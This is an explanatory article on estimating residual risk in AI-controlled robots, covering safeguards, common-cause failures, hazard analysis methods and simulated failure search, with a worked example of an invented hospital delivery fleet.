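# Residual risk in embodied AI: finding the failures that remain after model and physical safeguards, and estimating how often they happen

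## Residual risk and the two layers of protection before it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a physical machine, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a drone. It usually relies on a trained model that takes in camera images, often with a spoken or written instruction, and outputs motor commands. Most robots at work today are simpler. Around five million industrial robots repeat single tasks such as spray-painting cars. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that the more versatile AI-driven machines "remain glitchy".

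Unlike a chatbot's error, an embodied system's error can push a heavy object into a person. Engineers guard against this inside the model, by training it and checking its outputs, and outside the model, by limiting what the machine can physically do. The risk that remains once all safeguards are in place is called residual risk. In most of what follows, it means the probability of a harmful failure per unit of use.

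### One safeguard inside the model, one outside

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, plans a robot's tasks and leaves the individual movements to a second model. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ER 2 can detect people nearby, trigger safety functions and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. This is a model-level safeguard, a protection built into the AI model. It works only when the model recognises the person. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in earlier models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

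A physical-level safeguard sits outside the model and limits the machine's actions whatever the model outputs. Examples include speed limits, emergency stops and safety filters such as AEGIS, the subject of *VLSA* (2025). For each motion command the model proposes, AEGIS solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that satisfies a safety constraint. If the proposed command already satisfies the constraint, AEGIS leaves it unchanged.

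Developers expect to combine model and physical safeguards. For its on-device robot model, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends using a reasoning model to judge what is safe to attempt, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and manage balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

### What remains

The idea of residual risk is older than learned robot control. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk reduction measures. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. All products carry some risk, so the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than in the everyday sense of protection from every hazard. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July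 2025.

Residual risk is what remains after all safeguards, so both the designer's and the user's measures count. Electropedia (2013), an electrotechnical vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. For example, a hospital that keeps robots out of its emergency department lowers its own residual risk without changing the robot.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, apply these ideas to embodied AI at three levels. At the model level, developers train the AI to avoid dangerous actions. At the physical level, engineers constrain the machine to stay within safe limits even when the model errs, and where they can, they prove that the constraint works. Any such proof rests on assumptions, for example that other road users obey the traffic rules. The system level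 deals with the remaining risk, mainly the harm that occurs when one of the physical level's assumptions is false. He and colleagues compare the three levels to a person's moral education, physical restraint and society's punishment of crime. The last comparison is loose, because measuring a failure rate has little in common with punishment.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, instead uses four layers: model, system, evidence and deployment. It gives separate layers to the evidence for a safety claim and the work of keeping that claim true during operation. The three-level scheme is more useful to anyone who wants a numerical estimate because it includes a formula.

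### The formula, and an invented hospital

A hospital fleet of 200 delivery robots, each making 50 deliveries a day, would make 3.65 million deliveries a year. A failure is a contact that injures a person, and the target is fewer than one failure per million deliveries. At exactly one per million, the fleet would injure between three and four people a year.

The fleet and its figures are invented, and the fleet is large by present standards. Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026) reports that in a Moscow pilot that began in March 2026, six robots in two hospitals made just over 4,500 deliveries in three months. That is about eight per robot per day.

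He and colleagues define residual risk as an expected value:

**Residual risk = E[f(x)], where x follows the distribution P(x; φ, π)**

- **x** is a scenario, one sequence of events that the system may meet, with its surroundings. In the hospital it is one delivery, including everyone who crosses the robot's path.
- **f(x)** is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
- **φ** (phi) stands for the behaviour of the system: the model, the safeguards, the motors and the brakes.
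- **π** (pi) stands for the behaviour of the surroundings, such as floors, lifts, patients and staff.
- **P** gives the probability of each scenario, given that system in those surroundings.
- **E** is the average of f over all scenarios, with each one weighted by its probability.

Because f is always 0 or 1, its average is the share of deliveries that injure someone. Suppose a robot skids on a wet floor near a person in one delivery out of 100,000, and one skid in twenty causes an injury. Skids then cause 0.5 injuries per million deliveries, half of what the target allows.

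In the formula, residual risk depends on both the system and its surroundings, so the same robot can meet the target in one building and miss it in another. A software update changes φ, and a winter with crowded corridors changes π.

Some parts of π, like the weather or visiting hours, don't depend on what the robot does, but others change in response to it. For example, staff who learn that the robots always stop may begin to step in front of them. For these responsive variables, He and colleagues propose assuming the worst reasonable behaviour, within limits set by law and knowledge of the field.

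Deliberate attacks are outside the scope set by He and colleagues. An attacker looks for a scenario that causes a failure and then brings it about. A combination of events that would happen once in a billion ordinary deliveries can happen every night once somebody knows of it, so there is no stable frequency to put into P. The estimates of residual risk in the following sections therefore cover only accidents.

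### Severity in place of 0 and 1

If every injury scores 1, a bruised ankle counts the same as a broken hip. The formula also works with f graded by severity, but it then gives the average severity per scenario instead of a failure rate.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grades the severity of safety violations by simulated robot arms. One of its rules caps contact force at 200 newtons. The severity score is 0 up to that cap, rises linearly to 1 at 400 newtons, and stays at 1 above that. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, though a plain count records one violation for each. Each run takes the score of its worst violation, and the average over all runs equals the share of unsafe runs multiplied by their mean severity. The model with the best safety record on the tabletop tasks was unsafe in 18.0% of runs and had an average score of 0.104, so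 its unsafe runs averaged about 0.58.

Fan and colleagues caution that equal scores under different rules do not mean equal harm. A graded f also requires a choice about how to weigh minor harms against severe ones. If a bruise scores 0.01 and a death scores 1, a hundred bruises count as much as a death, and we cannot settle by measurement whether they should. The hospital example counts every injury as 1, which avoids the question.

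### Harm is not the same as a task left undone

A failure is an outcome that harms people or property. If a delivery robot waits outside a broken lift until its battery runs down, that is only a task failure, because the delivery did not arrive but no person or property was harmed. Low residual risk does not make a robot useful, since a robot that never left its charging dock would have almost no residual risk.

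Harm is easier to miss when the robot completes its task. Fan and colleagues took recordings of AI models performing existing simulated tasks and rescored them for safety. On the tabletop tasks, fifteen models had success rates above 90%, but each broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. On kitchen tasks, models broke a rule in 38% to 56% of their *successful* runs. The simulations contain no people, and the rules cover things like contact force, the tilt of a carried object and the shoving of objects that aren't part of the task, so these percentages don't directly measure injuries. They do show that a success rate can't substitute for a safety record.

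Failing to complete a task can also cause harm. For example, a late delivery of medicine may hurt a patient. The hospital's definition of failure includes only contact that injures someone, so a hospital concerned about harm from late deliveries would have to count it separately.

### Rates need an exposure and an operating domain

Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, in miles, hours or tasks. Multiplying it by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which results in 100 mistakes a day. The hospital fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day, and its target allows an average of one injury every 100 days.

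The unit used to express a rate also matters. Robots covered 1,682 kilometres in 2,685 deliveries at one of the two Moscow hospitals, and 360 kilometres in 1,905 deliveries at the other. If both had the same injury rate per delivery, the hospital with the shorter routes would have more than three times the injury rate per kilometre. Both units are valid, but comparing a rate per delivery with a rate per kilometre requires knowing the length of the routes. Comparing rates across industries is harder still, since aviation counts by the flight hour and warehouse robotics may count by the item.

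The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the system is approved. A failure rate measured in quiet corridors at night is a poor guide to the rate in an emergency department at noon. Developers set limits on the operating domain in their documents. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) instructs users not to use the model in safety-critical work, such as healthcare. The card for the on-device model reports testing mainly on standing two-armed robots and excludes the risks of mobile platforms from its scope. Test results from either model would not apply to a hospital delivery fleet.

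### The verified region and the rest

He and colleagues do not propose to estimate the whole of the residual risk by testing. They divide the scenarios in two. The verified region, written Ω (omega), is the set of scenarios in which engineers have proved safety under stated assumptions. A safety claim then has two parts:

**f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and the contribution to E[f(x)] from all x outside Ω is less than θ**

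Here θ (theta) is the highest residual risk that the claim allows. The model and physical levels supply the proof for Ω, and statistics at the system level must cover the cases outside it. In the hospital, Ω might contain the deliveries in which the floor is dry, the sensors work, the robot keeps to its speed limit, and every person comes into view early enough for the brakes to stop it. The spilled water, the blanket over the sensor and the child running out of a doorway would fall outside Ω.

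The division reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose that nine deliveries in ten fall inside Ω. The remaining tenth may use up the whole allowance of one injury per million deliveries, so up to ten per million of these remaining deliveries can cause an injury. Each test among them also replaces ten tests spread over all deliveries. The division does not reduce errors from an inaccurate simulation, which He and colleagues prove are just as large as before.

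Engineers can draw the boundary of Ω too broadly. If they define it as "the second-floor corridor" and forget to add "when dry", a skid on a wet floor falls inside a region whose risk they have recorded as zero. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, notes that engineers often compute safe regions from simplified models, and that a region that looks safe on paper may contain hidden pockets of failure. DNV therefore treats such a region as a candidate that still needs testing against a more realistic model.

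### Three ways to claim safety

The strongest safety guarantee is a proof that f(x) = 0 in every scenario. Such a proof is sometimes possible for simple machines in simple surroundings. For a robot among people, the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the surroundings, and the time needed to verify a neural network can grow exponentially with its size. Simplifying the problem makes the computation feasible, but the proof must then rely on worst-case assumptions throughout, and a robot that must be provably safe against any movement by anyone may hardly move at all. He et al. know of no driverless car that anyone has shown to be crash-free in real traffic.

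Testing alone requires much less, since one only has to run the system many times and count the failures. Simulated tests are cheap, but the simulation differs from the world and may understate the risk. Real-world tests are slow and expensive, and the failures hurt people. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because most ordinary tests cover uneventful scenarios. If the hospital fleet injured ten people per million deliveries, ten times its target, about nine days in ten would still pass without an injury.

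He et al. argue for a claim between these two, a proved upper limit on the failure rate (E[f(x)] < θ), which they call provable probabilistic safety. It tolerates failure in some scenarios as long as the overall failure rate stays below θ, so developers can use statistical methods where exhaustive proof is infeasible. Unlike a test result alone, it must also account for the ways the test could mislead. Developers can lower θ in steps as they fix the failures that testing finds.

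"Proved" means less here than in mathematics, because a statistical limit holds only with a stated confidence and under certain assumptions. The assumptions DNV lists include that the simulator or test setup reflects the real system well enough and that normal operating conditions are described correctly. DNV still prefers such a limit to "we found no failures in this sample", because other people can examine and challenge explicit assumptions.

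The scheme is a proposal from an article arguing for a direction of research, not an established standard. He and colleagues say that a general framework for complex systems has yet to be developed. The system also has to be verified again after every software update, and they know of no effective way to handle this in practice. In older quantitative risk assessment, different experts reached different answers for the same system. He and colleagues claim that their method improves on this by relying less on opinion, since it draws its scenarios from a model of the real environment. This is only partly true, because somebody still has to set the boundary of Ω and decide how often a child runs out of a doorway in the model of the hospital.

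## How failures pass through both layers

For the hospital robot to injure someone, the model usually has to propose a dangerous motion and the physical safeguard has to let it through. Even a safeguard that comes with a proof can let a dangerous motion through, because the proof covers only the situations that its assumptions describe. Some injuries also happen while every safeguard works as its designers intended.

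### False assumptions

A safety filter that keeps a robot from hitting people needs figures for how fast people move and how hard the robot can brake. Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1 metre per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second on a dry floor. It stops in half a second, after 25 centimetres. If the filter's designers assume that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, the filter must allow for someone approaching head-on to cover 80 centimetres in that time. Ignoring reaction time, it must start braking the robot by the time the gap is 1.05 metres.

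A nurse running at 4 metres per second closes that gap in about a fifth of a second, while the robot is still moving at more than half its speed. On a wet floor, where the brakes are a quarter as effective, the robot meets even a walking person at about 0.8 metres per second. In both cases, the filter's calculation is correct but uses one wrong number. The model won't slow the robot down for the wet floor if the water doesn't show in the camera image.

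If the designers assumed a running person and a wet floor from the start, the robot would need a gap of 9 metres and would stand still in any busy corridor. Worst-case assumptions have this drawback, as He and colleagues point out.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety filters need engineers to define unsafe situations in advance, which often fails outside orderly surroundings. Formally verifying the safeguard's software does not remove the problem. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), a formally verified program supervises an unverified robot and intervenes when it breaks a safety rule. The verification applies mainly to the program's own decisions. It can establish that the program will order a stop when its input shows a person nearby, but not that the input is correct or that the brakes will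 work.

### Harm that no physical limit describes

A household robot that heats a metal bowl in a microwave may start a fire. He et al. give this as an example of a robot that lacks safety knowledge. The robot can do this without exceeding any limit on speed, force or position, so a physical safeguard allows every motion, and only the model's own knowledge can prevent the fire.

Kim and colleagues call this a matter of decision safety, meaning whether an action is appropriate in its context. A physical filter handles action safety well, which covers collisions, joint limits and forces, but it can't detect the danger of handing someone a knife. In the hospital, a push below the robot's force limit may have no effect on a porter but topple a patient taking a first walk after a hip operation.

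*WAtcher* (2026) reports what a purely geometric safeguard missed in 400 trials of AI-controlled manipulation. The safeguard had the exact shape of every object, which a deployed robot would not have. It checked whether the commanded joint positions and speeds were within their limits and whether the arm's sweep would hit any object in the scene. It cut trials in which the robot broke a motion limit from 8 to 1. Trials in which an object lost its support fell only from 56 to 49, because geometry does not show whether a grip or a support will hold. In all, 60 trials remained hazardous. A safeguard with a model of friction and weight might catch some of the drops, but it would still allow the metal bowl.

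To cover such cases, Kim and colleagues propose a second gate that screens the robot's plans for bad decisions before the physical filter checks its motions. These gates often use a language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues concede that such judges can hallucinate and that plan screening works much less well in unfamiliar conditions. The robot's own model is also most likely to go wrong in those conditions.

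### Dangerous fallbacks

A safeguard can also cause an injury when it works as designed. The usual reason for an emergency stop is that somebody is standing close to the robot. If the stop cuts the power, a wheeled robot stays where it is, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so it falls and could hit that person. A 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 600 joules as it falls.

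Engineers have not solved this problem, and AI models now control more of the robot's body. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 controls entire humanoids, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper body. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that recent research topics include control methods for hardware faults and falls, and that safety standards lag behind the technology.

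Driverless cars have a similar problem. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian because it began to pull over when it should have stayed still.

The hospital's wheeled robots can still hurt someone by stopping suddenly in front of a porter pushing a bed. Suppose the fleet makes an emergency stop in one delivery out of 100, mostly for false alarms, and one stop in 10,000 injures a person. Those stops alone would cause one injury per million deliveries, the most the target allows. A more sensitive safeguard would prevent some collisions but cause more stops, so total injuries could rise or fall.

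### Shared sensors

Suppose the hospital robot's model and its collision filter use the same camera to locate people, and a passing trolley knocks the camera a few degrees to one side. The model plans a path across floor that appears empty. The filter checks the path against the same shifted image and approves it. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail for the same reason.

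Giving the filter its own sensor only partly solves the problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists shared causes of failure as one weakness of designs that use monitors to guard an autonomous system. Separate monitors may depend on the same outside service, such as GPS, or their sensors may perform poorly in the same situations. For example, a camera and a laser scanner can both miss a glass door.

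The two layers sometimes share a component by design. In Google DeepMind's system, the reasoning model that plans the robot's tasks also detects people and triggers the safe stop. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) similarly describes triggering low-level physical safety systems, such as collision avoidance, "when needed". If the model fails to detect a person, it may plan a motion towards them and also fail to trigger the stop. A collision-avoidance system that runs continuously with its own sensor would not depend on the model in this way.

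### The Swiss cheese picture and the missing overlap

Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image that the psychologist James Reason popularized in accident research. Each slice has holes, so "no single slice is a perfect barrier", but the stack helps to prevent accidents because a hazard must pass through the holes in every slice to cause one.

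The Swiss cheese model fairly describes why several safeguards are better than one. Google DeepMind does not claim that the holes are in unrelated places, but readers could easily assume so and multiply the safeguards' failure rates.

Suppose the hospital's model proposes a dangerous motion in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries, and the physical safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 of these motions. For simplicity, suppose also that every missed motion injures someone. If the two failures are independent, the rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one injury per million deliveries. That is about 4 injuries a year, which is right at the target's limit.

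Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous motions have a cause that also blinds the safeguard, such as the shifted camera. The safeguard misses all of these and still misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

**Failure rate = p × [c + (1 − c) × m]**

Here p is the rate of dangerous motions (0.001), c is the share with a common cause (0.05), and m is the safeguard's miss rate for the rest (0.001). The injury rate is 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 51 per million deliveries. The fleet would injure 186 people a year, roughly one every two days.

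| Dangerous motions with a common cause | Injuries per million deliveries | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 4 |
| 0.1% | 2 | about 7 |
| 1% | 11 | about 40 |
| 5% | 51 | about 186 |

If one dangerous motion in 1,000 has a cause that also makes the safeguard fail, the injury rate doubles. When that share is large, making the safeguard more reliable on the other motions prevents few injuries. At 5%, a safeguard ten times as reliable on those motions would reduce the yearly total only from 186 injuries to 183, while halving the share would reduce it to about 95.

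The 5% is invented, and the real share would be hard to guess. A test with randomly placed obstacles could show 1 miss in 1,000 and still not measure the overlap, so the hospital would have to test the safeguard on motions the model gets wrong. That test need not be huge. If the hospital ran 100 of the model's dangerous motions in a closed hall, with dummies in place of patients, the safeguard would miss about five at an overlap of 5%, and probably none if the failures were independent.

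Some pairs of safeguards can overlap much more than others. In experiments on vision-based landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that combining different kinds of runtime monitor gave nearly the sum of their separate gains, but one monitor added almost nothing when paired with another.

Established safety standards require engineers to show independence. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and the mechanism that monitors it. Engineers must look for and remove common causes of failure and ways that one part's failure could make the other fail. They may then treat the learned component as if safety did not depend on it, and place the whole safety requirement on the monitor. Engineers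 would struggle to show this independence for a robot whose model triggers its safe stop, unless another safeguard could stop the robot without the model.

### One fault in 200 robots

Separate machines can also fail from a common cause. All 200 hospital robots run the same model, so if one would make a mistake in a given situation, any of them would. Suppose the hospital polishes its floors and the model, after a recent update, mistakes reflections for open space, causing an injury in one delivery out of 1,000.

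On a single robot making 50 deliveries a day, the fault would cause one injury every 20 days. Across the fleet, it causes ten injuries on the first day, before anyone has had much time to work out what is wrong. That is nearly three years' worth of injuries at the target rate.

The formula for residual risk does not show this difference, because it gives an average. A fleet that injures ten people in one day and nobody for the next 1,000 days has about the same failure rate as a fleet that injures one person every 100 days. The hospital may reasonably consider the first fleet worse. Its long record without injuries is also less reassuring, because deliveries by 200 robots are not independent tests of a fault that depends on the floor polish.

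### What a certified failure rate covers

Some robot safeguards come with a certified failure rate, but this is not the same as the miss rate in the calculation above. The certified rate usually comes from ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions. For example, a laser scanner, the logic that reads it and the relay that cuts the motors might together perform one safety function. The standard grades these functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For level d, common in industrial robots, the range is one in ten million to one in a million.

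A dangerous failure here means a fault that prevents the safety function from working, such as a relay welded shut so that it no longer cuts the power. If the 200 hospital robots ran around the clock, they would operate for a total of 1.75 million hours a year. At level d, the fleet could average between about 0.2 and 1.8 dangerous failures a year. Each would injure someone only if a person needed the stop before staff or a self-test found the fault.

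The 186 injuries a year in the worked example involve no fault of this kind. The scanner, logic and relay can all be working properly while the robot skids on a wet floor or a glass door hides a person from the scanner. The certified rate also doesn't measure how often the model proposes a dangerous motion. ISO 13849 requires designers to deal with common causes of failure inside the safety function, such as heat that disables two redundant channels at once, but the certified rate doesn't cover causes that affect both the safety function and the AI model.

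*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places this gap in the history of robot safety. Functional safety, the oldest of three kinds, deals with random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Physical safety came with robots that share a workspace with people, and it limits contact force, pressure and energy. Behavioural safety deals with hazards caused by the system's own decisions when nothing has broken, and its standards are still being developed. Feng and colleagues stress that a robot needs all three.

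### Research on how faults spread

Feng and colleagues divide an embodied system into four layers: the physical parts, the system software that connects them, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the cloud services that supply data and updates. They then trace chains of faults across these layers. In one chain, a laser pulse hits a sensor, the perception software registers an obstacle that is not there, and the planner brakes hard. All three main chains begin with an attack, but they note that a chance reflection can cause the same perception error as the laser.

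The chains show that a fault in one layer can lead to harm in another, but not how often this happens by accident. Feng and colleagues call them illustrative and leave a full classification of the routes to future research. Yang and colleagues argue similarly in their own survey that an early error changes the inputs every later stage depends on.

*CREATE* (2026) reports that deliberately injected hardware errors did far more damage in a robot's planner than in its controller. It attributes the difference to the controller running much more often. The controller can replace a bad motor command moments later, but the robot keeps following a bad plan until the planner runs again.

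Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated robot arm with four kinds of fault: delayed sensor data, a slipping grip, targets out of reach and corrupted plans. Two planners, the language model Llama-3 and a simple script, each attempted 75 runs under matching conditions. Excluding the runs with corrupted plans, both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs, so Llama-3's ability to reason gave no protection against a slipping grip.

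With corrupted plans, the script succeeded every time and Llama-3 never did. This comparison is of limited use because the script did not send its plans through the text format that Joy corrupted. A validation step rejected the damaged plans before the arm moved, so the task failed but the safeguard worked. The study covers one task, with five runs for each planner at each fault setting. Its monitor counts a collision as violent only above 3,000 newtons, 15 times the force cap in *SafeVLA-Bench*, so it would miss many contacts that could hurt a person.

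Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to attach a number to each route. They describe a failure path as a sequence of faults through layers such as sensors, data, computing, timing and motors, and give it a score:

**Risk score = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K**

K measures how much the safeguards help. It is the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them. Karim and colleagues compute it from a model in which the system moves between states such as "compromised", "contained" and "catastrophic" at set rates.

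In the warehouse example, bad sensor data delays a robot's computation so much that the robot misses its deadline for stopping. The probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.506 with the safeguards in place and about 0.77 without them, a ratio (K) of 1.527. The final score is 2,563,283.

The score has seven digits, but its inputs are not that precise. The formula uses 1.8 million for severity and 1.65 for amplification, and halving the severity would halve the operational risk, which makes up nearly all of the score. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that experts assigned these values and that nobody has yet calibrated them against real operations. In 5,000 simulated runs with varied inputs, the 95th percentile was 6.8 million, more than two and a half times the mean, and that spread depends on the input ranges used.

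The method also treats the five factors above the line as independent, which Karim and colleagues list as a problem for future work. For safeguards, however, they let engineers multiply the benefits only when the safeguards act roughly independently, and require a joint model when they overlap. The hospital could use such scores to compare two designs of its robot if the same experts rated both, but it could not convert a score of 2.6 million into injuries per million deliveries.

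## Searching for remaining failure modes and estimating how many are unseen

The hospital can estimate how often its robots skid on wet floors because someone identified wet floors as a hazard. A failure mode is a distinct way the system can fail, and it adds to the injury rate whether or not anyone has thought of it. Engineers look for unknown failure modes by analysing the design on paper, listing conditions that could expose its weaknesses, and running search programs in a simulator. Each method misses some, so the hospital also needs to estimate how many remain unseen.

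### Hazard analysis of one braking command

A fault tree starts from one harmful event and works backwards to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for a missile launch system.

The event "the robot fails to stop for a person in its path" happens if nothing commands the brakes in time or if the brakes don't hold. Either is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. Nothing commands the brakes only if the model and the collision filter both miss the person, so the analyst joins those two misses with an AND gate. The analyst continues down each branch to causes that need no further explanation, such as a worn brake, a wet floor or a knocked camera.

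The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of causes that are sufficient for the event. Causes that are sufficient alone deserve attention first, because no second safeguard would prevent the event. The wet floor is one such cause, as is the knocked camera if the model and the filter both use it.

An analyst who knows how often the basic causes occur can also use the gates to calculate a probability. That probability can be far too low if the tree leaves out shared causes, which accounted for 50 of the 51 injuries per million in the earlier example.

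A fault tree also covers only the causes of the event at its top, so a tree for "fails to stop" won't show that stopping can hurt someone.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, starts from commands instead of broken parts. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls the robot and what information comes back, from the nurse who orders a delivery down to the motors and sensors. The analyst then examines each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the brake command, they might be:

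| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't brake when it should | A patient steps out of a doorway and the robot drives on |
| It brakes when braking causes harm | It stops dead in front of a porter pushing a bed |
| It brakes too early or too late | It needs 25 centimetres to stop and starts braking at 20 |
| It brakes for too long or too short a time | It releases the brake on a ramp with someone just below it |

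Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each unsafe command. Often the controller has wrong information. For example, the collision filter may brake too late because it is set for a dry floor and receives no signal that a cleaner has just mopped. The hospital could then let cleaners mark a corridor as wet so that the robots slow down there.

STPA can find the accident with the porter even though every part of the robot works, but it doesn't show how often the accident will happen. Karim and colleagues criticize STPA and related methods for describing causal paths without estimating residual risk.

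Both methods also have trouble with a learned model. An analyst can write "the model fails to recognise a patient" in a box, but can't break that failure down into failures of the model's parts. The diagram therefore won't show, for example, that the model fails on patients in pale gowns against a white wall.

### Triggering conditions and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles released in June 2022, deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken. It does not cover hospital robots, but the hospital could borrow its method. The method centres on triggering conditions, which are features of a scenario that expose a weakness in the system and set off behaviour that can lead to harm.

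*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driverless car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors detect the load on other vehicles poorly. The ice is the triggering condition for this weakness, and the car wrongly keeps its usual distance. If the ice slides off, it may hit the car and injure the passengers. The falling ice can also trigger a second weakness, a badly specified evasive manoeuvre that may steer the car into a vehicle in the next lane.

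The search begins with a specification of the system and a list of hazards. Analysts look for weaknesses in how the system senses, decides and acts, and for conditions that would expose them. They rely on expert judgement, which they can support with systematic or exploratory methods. They then evaluate scenarios that contain those conditions. If the risk is too high, engineers change the design or restrict the system's use, and the process starts again.

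ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Searching for triggering conditions turns some unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, which engineers can then test and address. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard recommends exploring real surroundings and testing a fleet over a long period to deal with the scenarios that stay unknown. They reviewed methods for reducing road testing and found none that could replace it completely.

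Putze and colleagues show how to attach a probability to each known chain of events. Suppose one hospital delivery in 1,000 crosses a wet patch, and the robot fails to slow down in half of those. Suppose that one in 50 of these fast crossings ends in a skid near a person, and one such skid in 20 causes an injury:

**1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.5 injuries per million deliveries**

Adding up the probabilities of all the identified chains gives an upper limit on the probability of harm from those chains. The sum can be too high because two chains may describe the same accident. It can also be far below the total probability of harm because it leaves out chains that nobody has identified.

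The standard doesn't require this arithmetic. Putze and colleagues point out that it allows a purely qualitative evaluation of risk. They also criticise its definitions. It defines a triggering condition as one that contributes to "hazardous behavior" but never defines that term, so two teams could search the same system and disagree about what counts as a triggering condition.

### Automated search in simulation

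A search program can try far more scenarios than a group of analysts. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in the mid-2010s, trains such a program by reinforcement learning. At each moment of a simulated run, the program picks a disturbance, such as a patient's next step or an error in a distance reading. It gains points if the run ends in a failure and loses points for unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it learns to favour the most likely sequences of disturbances that lead to failure.

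The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance. It produces step-by-step recordings of failures, which engineers can replay. It can't find failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulated hospital has no glass doors, the method won't reveal that the robots drive into real ones.

Adaptive stress testing looks for dangerous sequences of events, while several methods from 2026 look for starting arrangements that are dangerous for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on picking up an object in simulation, varying the object, its position and its orientation.

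At first, the program generates a batch of random scenes and runs the one least like any scene it has already tried. Once it has seen both successes and failures, it trains a small predictor on the results. One version of the method then gives each new candidate scene a score:

**Score = α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from scenes already tried**

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the weight α (alpha) rises during testing to at most 0.85. Suppose scene A has a predicted failure chance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while scene B has 0.3 and 0.9. Early on, at α = 0.1, B scores 0.84 and A scores 0.26, so the program picks the more distant scene. Late in the search, at α = 0.85, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.39, so it picks the scene with the higher predicted chance of failure. The distance term keeps the program from repeatedly finding the same failure.

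Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, searched for the boundary between success and failure. A simulated robot arm with a scripted controller first attempted 10,000 pick-and-place tasks, with settings such as friction and object weight spread evenly over their ranges. Another 10,000 attempts concentrated on the settings where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. These attempts produced a formula for the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time, which is about 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. An engineer could use such a formula to limit what the robot may carry.

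### A found failure does not come with a probability

GR00T-N1.6, one of the models that Kanwal and colleagues tested, succeeded in 64.4% of scenes chosen by a simpler method but 34.7% of those chosen by FATE-VLA. *VLAMotor* (2026), another search method, produced failure rates above 88% on every task in 1,200 tests of three models. In Kim's experiment, the focused search instead raised the arm's success rate from 33.3% to 63.9%, because the second round left out many settings in which the arm nearly always failed.

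These percentages depend on which scenes the program selected, so they aren't failure rates for a robot at work. Even Kim's evenly spread settings don't match how often slippery or heavy objects come up in a warehouse. Most of the failures are task failures. Across Kim's two rounds, only a fifth of the arm's failures were collisions, and the rest were dropped objects, missed grasps and attempts that ran out of time.

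Suppose a search program finds that someone is injured in 300 of 1,000 simulated hospital deliveries, always when a child runs out of a doorway while a trolley blocks the laser scanner. The 30% measures how well the program searches, and the hospital still has to find out how often the situation occurs in real deliveries. If the situation always causes an injury, the injury rate would be a hundred times the target if it occurred in one delivery out of 10,000, but negligible if it occurred in one out of a billion.

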